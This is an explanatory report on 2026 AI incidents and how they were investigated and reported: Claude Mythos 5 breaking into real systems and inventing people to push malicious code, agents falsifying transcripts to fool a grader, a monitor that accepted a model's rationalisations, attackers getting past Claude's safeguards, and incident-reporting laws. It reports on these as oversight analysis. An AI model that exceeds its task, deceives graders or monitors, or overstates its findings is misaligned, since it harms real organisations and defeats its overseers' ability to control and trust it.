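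This explanation was the more favorable one for Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the company used it in a letter to Congress, writing that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked the letter back. Mowshowitz also says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since agreed that the company could have handled this better.

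By the end of August Anthropic was describing the incidents as partly a failure of alignment. In September it published experiments on Claude Mythos 5, the model that had uploaded the software package. Researchers changed the evidence in the original transcript and restarted the model from various points. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident.

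Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue. The company said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It still found no sign that any of the models had pursued a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what it had done.

The correction went against Anthropic's interests, and it published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check the analysis. OpenAI had published only short excerpts. But Anthropic kept the other transcripts private and had not yet studied the January incident in the same depth.

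One of the experiments raises doubts about any search that relies on AI readers. Anthropic ran a new monitor, which reads chains of thought for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, on the transcripts of the incidents. It would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. GPT-5.6 Sol had also interpreted transcripts favorably when it read them for METR at OpenAI. In its September search, Anthropic used Claude to read Claude's transcripts. That search found the Mythos 5 incident, so Claude did not make the same mistake as the monitor, but Anthropic already knew about the case.

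Chains of thought may also be less reliable than they look. Anthropic disclosed in its August post that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for what they wrote in their chains of thought. It tries hard to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

### What METR made of the risk report

Anthropic regularly publishes a risk report arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the August 2026 edition raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". That edition assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July. At least two of the four break-ins had happened by then, and Anthropic knew of none of them.

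In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models probably lack the strong covert capabilities they would need to do serious harm unnoticed. It also argues that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment. METR published its assessment of this argument on 20 October.

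Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, whereas for a review in March, METR (2026) had also received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or cut any part of it. METR reports that Anthropic cut nothing, and that Anthropic's comments led to minor changes but altered no conclusion.

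METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

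These judgements are compatible, as some invented figures show. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden misalignment, and a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is 0.1%. If a more capable successor raises the second figure to 20%, the overall risk rises to 2%, even though the chance of misalignment hasn't changed. An assurance that depends on limited capability therefore has to be renewed with every model. Evidence that the models were well aligned would last longer, but METR thought that part of the case was weak.

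The break-ins also weaken one of Anthropic's arguments against hidden misalignment, which is based on its experience with earlier models. That experience includes only the misbehaviour that Anthropic noticed, and it had not yet found the January incident when it wrote the report. None of the break-ins showed the severe, pervasive misalignment that the argument is about. But Anthropic overlooked an attack on another company for seven months, so it has less reason to trust its impression of how its models behaved. In September, it conceded that its testing before release had given no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the break-ins.

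### Examples that the public did not see

METR also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding the examples, but without them, people who could read only the public report would think better of the monitoring than METR did.

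In the public version, Anthropic admitted that filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons had failed to run on 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also discusses a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. METR's review shows that, at least on monitoring, Anthropic knew of worse problems than it published, though readers of these admissions could reasonably have assumed otherwise.

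Anthropic had conceded some of METR's points in the report itself. Its list of limitations includes the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than it believes. It had also changed the terms for outside reviewers by the time METR's review appeared. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis. Jurkovic and colleagues had started under the old terms and had no such access.

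METR had deeper access in its next study of Anthropic, which examined how far AI had sped up the company's own research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August, held about fifteen interviews and took no fee, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public couldn't see it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

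METR could list the kinds of evidence it had seen and say which it could not discuss, so readers at least know what was left out. They still have to take METR's word for much of what that evidence showed. In October, METR had read one document, and Anthropic cut nothing from METR's review. In November, METR knew far more but could show less of its evidence. Better access makes an outside investigator's judgement more reliable, but it doesn't by itself let anyone else check that judgement.

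The November findings also bear on how long METR's reassurance will last. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. If limited capability is the main reason to think the risk is low, that reason will stop applying sooner if progress is faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low in this area too, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR had been blunter about the corresponding section of the February report, writing in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

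### A public body reports on itself

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident that July. It sells no models, so it had less to lose commercially than Anthropic or OpenAI. But it had a reputation to protect, and it depends on developers to let it test their models without the usual safeguards.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer refused to accept the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

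AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open to test the models' full capabilities. The agents' attacks began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice them until 28 July, when a general security alarm detected unusual data leaving its systems. It then stopped every run within an hour. OpenAI's announcement had been public for a week, and Anthropic had halted its own security tests two days before the attacks began. An urgent private warning from Anthropic might have persuaded AISI to close the connection in time, but neither organisation's first announcement mentions one.

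AISI openly admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, had no monitoring designed to watch these tests as they ran, and had set up some of the tasks wrongly. It also described itself as a capable organisation that had found the problem "through our own procedures". That is true but flattering, because the alarm was not built for that purpose. AISI's own staff ran the investigation, rather than a separate office like that of the SEC's inspector general. Like Anthropic, AISI planned to bring in METR and began auditing its past tests for behaviour it might have overlooked.

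Outsiders have better evidence about this incident than about Anthropic's break-ins because two organisations studied the transcripts and published separately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October, the same day as a second report from AISI. Their figures match, since Anthropic counts nine runs in which Mythos 5 exceeded its instructions, and AISI's total of ten includes one by GPT-5.6 Sol.

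XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compares Anthropic's and AISI's analyses, which both found that newer models misbehaved far less than Mythos 5 in similar tests but differ on why. Anthropic suggests that better training may be part of the reason. AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised a test, in which case the improvement might disappear outside one. Anthropic sells the newer models, so it has a commercial interest in the first explanation. It had raised a similar doubt about its own simulated tests in September, but because AISI had the same transcripts, readers did not have to rely on Anthropic to raise it again.

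## Developers' reports on criminals and spies using their models

Two organisations had the transcripts of AISI's test. But when a customer misuses a model, the developer usually has the customer's conversations with it, the victim has whatever traces the attack left, and neither can normally see the other's evidence.

### From alert to published case

A misuse investigation often begins with a classifier, a program that scores activity for signs of prohibited use. Investigators then read the flagged conversations or have a model summarise them, and look for other accounts the same people control. They ban the accounts, may warn victims and the police, and decide how much to publish.

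Developers link accounts mostly through small clues. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a few accounts that drafted emails to American officials and analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. The users wrote to ChatGPT in the simplified characters of mainland China, rather than the traditional ones usual in Hong Kong, and mostly during mainland office hours. OpenAI concluded that the accounts "likely originated in China". Some users disclose what they do, such as a person in a Cambodian fraud network who gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

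Investigators also have to decide when to act. An immediate ban limits the harm, but the developer can no longer see what the group does next, and the group learns that it has been noticed.

### Why these conversations are hard to share

Misuse records contain information about real people, unlike the transcripts OpenAI gave METR and Redwood, which recorded agents taking a test. The Cambodian network ran a fake dating service for Indonesian men. Its staff pasted messages into ChatGPT and had it write daily reports on each victim, including a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to extract at the end. OpenAI published a translated extract with details blacked out. Anyone who received the original would learn who had fallen for the scam and how much more the scammers thought they could take.

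To check OpenAI's judgement, an outside investigator would also need to see conversations that its classifiers had flagged wrongly. These could include conversations with security consultants, who ask many of the same questions as criminal hackers when testing a client's network but have done nothing to lose their right to privacy.

Police may want a developer to stay quiet while they identify suspects or track stolen money. The best proof that a model helped with a crime would be the exact requests that got past its safeguards and the working code it returned, but publishing these would also give other attackers the details most useful to them.

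These are good reasons to keep conversations private, but a developer can publish other evidence. Security companies routinely release indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses the attackers used and digital fingerprints of their files. Other organisations can search their own logs for these indicators without reading anybody's conversation. Publishing them prompts attackers to change their equipment, so a developer may need to delay, but it does much less harm than releasing transcripts.

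### Anthropic's espionage report of November 2025

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had stopped spies from using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks, but it published no indicators of compromise. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the activity in mid-September and spent ten days investigating its extent, banning accounts as it found them. The attackers targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in "a handful" of cases. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

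The report made separate claims about what happened, who did it and how much Claude helped, and outsiders would need different evidence to check each one.

The best evidence that the break-ins happened would come from the victims' own systems. Anthropic could see what the attackers asked Claude to do and what Claude reported back, but it conceded that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so its report of a successful break-in is weak evidence of one. Anthropic says it validated the successful cases, but it does not explain how, and it named no victims.

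Investigators normally identify attackers by comparing their equipment, tools and targets with those of earlier campaigns. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in its attribution but gave no reasons. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on freely available software, which reveals less about its users than custom-made tools do.

Anthropic inferred Claude's share of the work from the pace and volume of activity. In a shorter version on its website, Anthropic first wrote that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second". The next day it published an openly marked correction to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a rate hundreds of times lower. The request rate was one of the main pieces of published evidence for the AI's independence. Several requests a second is still too fast for someone typing, so the corrected rate proves automation. But an ordinary script can work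 at that speed too, so the rate doesn't show who made the decisions.

The full report also contains two worked examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. Claude's share of the working time was therefore between 86% and 99%. Anthropic's overall figure is lower, perhaps because it includes human work elsewhere in the campaign, but the company never explains what it was counting.

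Even if a report gave the exact share of the work that Claude did, readers would not know how much difference Claude made. Suppose a group could have broken into four organisations with its old tools and broke into five with Claude. Claude would have added only one victim, even if it did 90% of the work.

### The objections and the replies

Security researchers quickly criticized Anthropic's report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise and that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things". The Stack quotes a consultant who summed it up as "90% Flex 10% Value". According to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), some critics called the report "made up" and others thought Anthropic had overstated the incident. But CyberScoop also found people in the field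 who thought the report validated existing fears about AI-enabled hacking.

Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the attack outright. It said it had informed the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, any of whom could have exposed a fabrication. It also admitted that attackers had fooled its model and that the model was unreliable when they used it, both of which reflect badly on a product it sells. But Anthropic had a motive to exaggerate, since it argued in the same report that Claude's abilities made it "crucial for cyber defense".

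Beaumont's complaint about indicators is much stronger. Fingerprints of common tools might have been of little use, because legitimate security testers use the same tools, but addresses the attackers had used could have helped other organisations look for the same intruders. His point about familiar techniques is relevant to how much Claude helped, but it does not refute Anthropic's account, because Anthropic said the novelty was having an AI run ordinary tools with little supervision.

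Without victims' names, outsiders did not know whom to ask for confirmation. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the same way of working had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. This makes the 2025 account more plausible, but this evidence also comes from Anthropic.

### The Mexican break-ins

Better evidence that attackers could use Claude in this way came from conversations that a criminal left publicly accessible online. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found them while looking for traces of hackers. Gambit had no customer relationship with the attacker, so it could show reporters extracts that Anthropic would have had reason to keep private.

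The conversations showed that Claude objected at first, calling one set of instructions "red flags", but later ran thousands of commands on government networks. Gambit said the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Gambit later found that the campaign lasted from December 2025 to mid-February 2026 and reached nine government agencies, according to Live Science.

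Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, banned the accounts and accepted that the attacker had got past Claude's safeguards. Its statement does not make clear whether Anthropic had noticed anything before Gambit did. If it had not, it missed a large attack for weeks, shortly after saying it was expanding its detection in response to the espionage campaign.

OpenAI's account conflicts with Gambit's. Gambit said the attacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude got stuck, and received advice on moving through the networks and on the risk of detection. OpenAI said it had identified attempts to break its rules and that its tools "refused to comply with these attempts". Both statements could be true if ChatGPT refused the openly criminal requests and answered others that looked harmless, but then OpenAI's statement would be misleading. OpenAI could resolve this by saying which kinds of request its models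 answered.

Among the reported victims, Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. They may be right, but they may also have missed an intrusion, and public bodies have reasons not to admit one. Gambit also had something to gain from its research, which it published on the day it announced $61 million in funding.

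Gambit brought in a second firm, Dragos, which specialises in the security of industrial equipment, to study the attack on a water utility serving Monterrey. Dragos analysed more than 350 files and other traces. *AI in the Breach*, its report, concluded that current models give attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems, but can help someone already inside the office network notice such systems. This narrower finding is more useful to a water company deciding what to protect than the claim that "the AI did 90% of the work".

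### The Russian hotel campaign

By September 2026 Anthropic had changed what it published. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it includes indicators of compromise and tries to measure "uplift", meaning how much more harm attackers did with AI than they would have done without it, in speed, scale and depth. The report's first case is a group of Russian spies who targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and compromised hotel Wi-Fi providers to reach particular guests.

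Microsoft (2026) had described the hotel attacks six weeks earlier. It could see attacks on its own customers' accounts and devices, which Anthropic could not. Both companies connected the campaign to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Both reports also list malware with "CloudSync" in its name. Outsiders could not look for this kind of match in the 2025 case.

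The two accounts are not fully independent. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, and Anthropic described its attribution as consistent with public reporting. If each company relied partly on the other, their agreement about the culprit is weaker evidence than it appears. In another case, the Council on Foreign Relations avoided this problem by checking a claim against a public website, but secret services do not usually leave a public website to check.

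Even firms with evidence from victims can disagree about who was behind an attack. According to CPO Magazine, the security company ReliaQuest linked a similar hotel campaign to a group from a different agency, Russian military intelligence. Microsoft treats ReliaQuest's findings as part of the same activity, but thinks the two groups operate separately.

Microsoft has stronger evidence about the break-ins than about the role of AI. Microsoft says AI supported "a significant portion" of the operations, and one of its clues is that the programmer's notes in a piece of malware looked as if an AI might have written them. Anthropic had better evidence of AI's role because it had the group's conversations with Claude.

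Indicators let other organisations check whether the same attackers reached them. They cannot by themselves settle a disagreement like the one CPO Magazine describes, because two agencies of the same government may use similar methods. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reports that security experts largely applauded Anthropic's new report, and contrasts its indicators and detailed analysis with OpenAI's reports. He also notes that Anthropic gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse.

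### OpenAI's regular reports

OpenAI has published reports on misuse since early 2024. They cover more frauds and propaganda campaigns than break-ins, and OpenAI is often careful not to claim more than it knows. For the fake dating service, it warns that its main evidence is what the scammers typed. The scammers appeared to be making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify that. Scammers may exaggerate their takings to impress a supervisor, just as Claude's accounts of its break-ins were exaggerated.

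Outside evidence sometimes supports part of a case. OpenAI banned another group that posed as lawyers and offered to recover fraud victims' money. The FBI had publicly warned about the scam, as had at least one law firm that the group impersonated. Those warnings are good evidence that the fraud existed, but they do not show what ChatGPT contributed to it.

Propaganda is easier for outsiders to check because it is meant to be seen. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) said that Russian accounts had used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that researchers said the institute had falsely claimed them as affiliates. UNICEF denied being a partner, according to the Council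 on Foreign Relations, although the institute's website still listed it as one. The institute disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings. These checks support OpenAI's view that the institute was misleading people, but only OpenAI's account data link it to Russian users of ChatGPT.

OpenAI's cases also show that a model can matter little to an operation. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. In October 2026 OpenAI described a Russian front organisation in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the organisation published seemed to be original research by local employees, who apparently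 did not know whom they were working for.

### What a count of bans leaves out

The number of accounts a developer bans for misuse does not show how many offenders it missed. A developer that bans 1,000 accounts may have missed about 110 offenders if it catches 90% of them, or 9,000 if it catches 10%. A rise in bans from one year to the next could come from more misuse or from better detection.

Banned users can also return. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian propaganda operation that OpenAI had reported on a year earlier and had to ban again. The operation also used other companies' AI tools to make videos, so OpenAI could see only part of its work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company increasingly finds groups using several models.

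A developer needs a second source of cases, independent of its own detection, to estimate how many it misses. Suppose outsiders independently discover 20 operations and the developer had already caught 12 of them, or 60%. If the developer has caught 90 operations in total, the best estimate of the true total is 150 (90 / 0.6), so it missed about 60. This estimate is probably too low, because outsiders tend to find careless criminals, like the one who exposed his conversations in the Mexican case, and careful ones are more likely to escape both searches.

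In its September report, Anthropic said it had found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and pointed to the safeguards on Mythos. The safeguards may well have worked, but Anthropic would also have found nothing if it had missed the misuse, as it had missed its own models' break-ins. Anthropic also says it chose its cases because they were notable and novel, so readers cannot use them to estimate how common misuse is.

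Developers have little commercial reason to publish even this much. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's team for disrupting such threats and now works at Google, warned that some press coverage would blame Claude without mentioning that the public knew of the cases only because Anthropic had investigated them. He wrote that if nobody rewards companies for sharing their findings or requires them to share them, "they'll stop".

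## Laws that require developers to report incidents

Developers voluntarily published those misuse reports and most of what the public knows about the break-ins by AI models. Governments have begun to require some reporting. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act also requires some reporting, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Probably none of these laws required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

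### What the laws require

California and New York define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same words, and so does a similar law in Illinois, as Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). The definition covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
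- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

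The EU's definition of a "serious incident" has no such numbers. It includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
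| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office |
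| Is it public? | Probably not; yearly report to the legislature | No; anonymised yearly report from 2028 | No duty to publish |
| Can the recipient demand records? | No express power | No express power, but it can make rules requiring more information | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
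| Protection for staff who report | Limited | None in the act | The EU's general whistleblower rules |

The state penalties are small for the developers they apply to, which all have annual revenue above $500 million. For a developer with revenue of $10 billion, the EU's maximum penalty would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum of $1 million. California's attorney general enforces that state's penalties, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

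Whistleblower protection is also weak. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of employees who qualify. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the catastrophic dangers employees can report must meet the same threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion. An OpenAI employee who worried in May that agents were reaching the open internet might have struggled to show that this risked harm on that scale. SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, from retaliation. New York's legislators dropped whistleblower protection from the RAISE Act altogether, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

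### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody died or was injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception clause could have applied.

Arnold and Llerena examined that clause in July. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, and that the test was arguably not designed to make them do so. They wrote that a materially greater catastrophic risk would be the hardest part to show, because the attack fell far short of mass injury or enormous damage.

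The evidence for deception became stronger later in August. METR and Redwood found that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts to fool the test's grader, although a lawyer could argue that a grader is not part of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". The agents had also carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the law lists both among the routes to catastrophe. The Office of Emergency Services may still have been right about the threshold. But Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published most of this evidence. Arnold and Llerena point out that the law requires a report only when facts about deception and risk are already known, even though the report might be the source of those facts.

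In Europe, whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach depends on which model was responsible. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that the AI Act requires incident reports only for models that a developer has placed on the market. The research model that carried out most of the breach was never placed on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for about 5% of the agents involved, so the European Commission could argue that Sol's part required a report. It would also have to show that the harm was serious. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a strong argument that it didn't have to report the breach to the Commission, even though companies often test such models with fewer safeguards than the ones they sell.

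The state laws do better on this point because they cover a model based on the computing power used to train it, whether or not the developer releases it. Developers must also report whether an incident involved internal use. However, New York's law would not apply to an unreleased model that OpenAI built and ran entirely in other states.

Large developers must also send both states summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York requires these summaries every three months unless the developer and the state agree on another schedule. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law sets no minimum standard for these assessments, a developer can report less by assessing less.

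### When the clock would have started

OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on about 20 July. If all three laws had been in force and had covered the attack, a report would have been due on 23 July in New York, 25 July under the EU's Code (which allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach), and 4 August in California. OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July, before any of these deadlines. By then, as KQED notes, Hugging Face had stopped the attack by itself.

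The period for reporting an incident can start earlier in New York than in California. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that California requires a report only when an incident has definitely happened, while New York requires one when the developer reasonably believes an incident has happened. On 5 July OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the program that supplied their software. If that had given OpenAI a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident had occurred, its report under New York's law would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face.

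But the takeover on 5 July injured nobody, so it would have had to satisfy the deception clause too. What OpenAI knew would also have been in dispute, because it says the leaders handling the July outage did not know or understand what its responders had learned in June. The New York law refers to the developer "learning facts" but does not specify which employees must learn them. Starting the reporting period earlier would probably not have produced an earlier warning unless the state had also lowered its threshold for reporting.

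Deadlines that run from discovery also don't require developers to look for incidents. Claude broke into a company in January 2026, and Anthropic found out in August. Under a 72-hour rule, Anthropic could have reported the break-in seven months after it happened and still met the deadline. The Code partly deals with this problem. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, developers that sign the Code must watch news reports, research and incident databases for serious incidents, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them. California and New York let members of the public report incidents directly to the state. The researchers who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki could have sent their evidence through such a channel.

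### Investigations and attempts to change the laws

Authorities that sought OpenAI's records in 2026 mostly did not use the new reporting systems. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company weeks after 15 states told it to preserve documents, according to The Next Web. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the attack. Subpoenas can uncover the emails and decisions that OpenAI's own report left out, so these inquiries may reveal more than a required incident report would have.

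It is hard to tell how well SB 53 has worked. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying. The Office of Emergency Services' first yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

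In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The legislative session had only a week left. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, still said that California would need to ensure that the government received enough information about serious incidents.

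New York changed its law before it took effect. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, brought several definitions closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Congress could override both states' laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would block state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The ban would cover laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*), which could well include SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The dispute over whether Washington can displace state AI laws continued at the end of November, when Broadband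 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) described a privacy group's opposition to every such attempt since December 2025. New York's law lets its new office accept reports that a developer makes under an equivalent federal rule, provided that New York gets copies.

### What a useful report would contain

A developer can satisfy either state law with very little information. New York's law requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. California's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lists the same items. OpenAI could have met these requirements in a few sentences, without mentioning its prompts, the agents' reasoning or the warnings its staff had seen.

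Ezell and colleagues designed a framework for finding the causes of AI agent incidents, and it shows how much more an investigator needs. They sort causes into three groups:

- *System factors* are the developer's choices, such as the training data and methods, the standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools.
- *Contextual factors* come from the particular task and its surroundings, such as an unclear request, a faulty tool or a web page with hidden commands.
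- *Cognitive errors* are visible failures in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The term does not assume that agents think as people do.

All three groups of factors seem to have contributed to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour in training, which is a system factor. The context included tasks that may have been impossible and a software-package program with exploitable flaws. Many agents then recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, which is a failure of decision-making. If they had mistaken Hugging Face for part of the test, it would have been a failure of understanding, which clearer labels might have prevented. Labels are unlikely to stop an agent that already recognises that an attack is outside its task.

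Investigators can use different records to test different explanations. Logs of version changes can show whether an update introduced a fault, and users' prompts show what task the agent received. The chain of thought and the record of the agent's actions are relevant to all three groups of explanations.

Ezell and colleagues propose that every report include redacted logs, the exact versions of the model and the surrounding system, and a description of the agent's tools. The developer would keep the complete timestamped logs and its training records, and provide them to investigators on request. For severe incidents, investigators might also need to rerun the events with the same model and settings. The unusually generous access that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood would have fallen short of this proposal. OpenAI shared more than a thousand transcripts, but it did not reconstruct the timestamps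 and had shut down the main model.

The EU's Code comes closest to it. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, incident reports under the Code cover a timeline, the chain of events, the harm, the model's involvement, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. But when the Code was still a draft, Ezell and colleagues objected that the EU had not explained how to carry out that analysis or what evidence to use. They also warned that regulators may lack the expertise to check the analysis.

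The Code requires developers to keep their incident documentation for five years, but this doesn't help if they deleted the logs before they noticed the incident. Anthropic could find its January break-in only because it still had the test transcripts. If a customer's agent had done the same thing and Anthropic had kept the logs for only 30 days, the evidence might already have been deleted.

### Legal risk and early mistakes

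A detailed report can create legal trouble for the developer that writes it. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting incidents fully. The New York law gives companies some reason to worry because the office that receives incident reports must consider passing them to the attorney general, although the reports are exempt from public records requests. A cautious company lawyer might tell engineers to put less in writing, which would leave investigators worse off than before.

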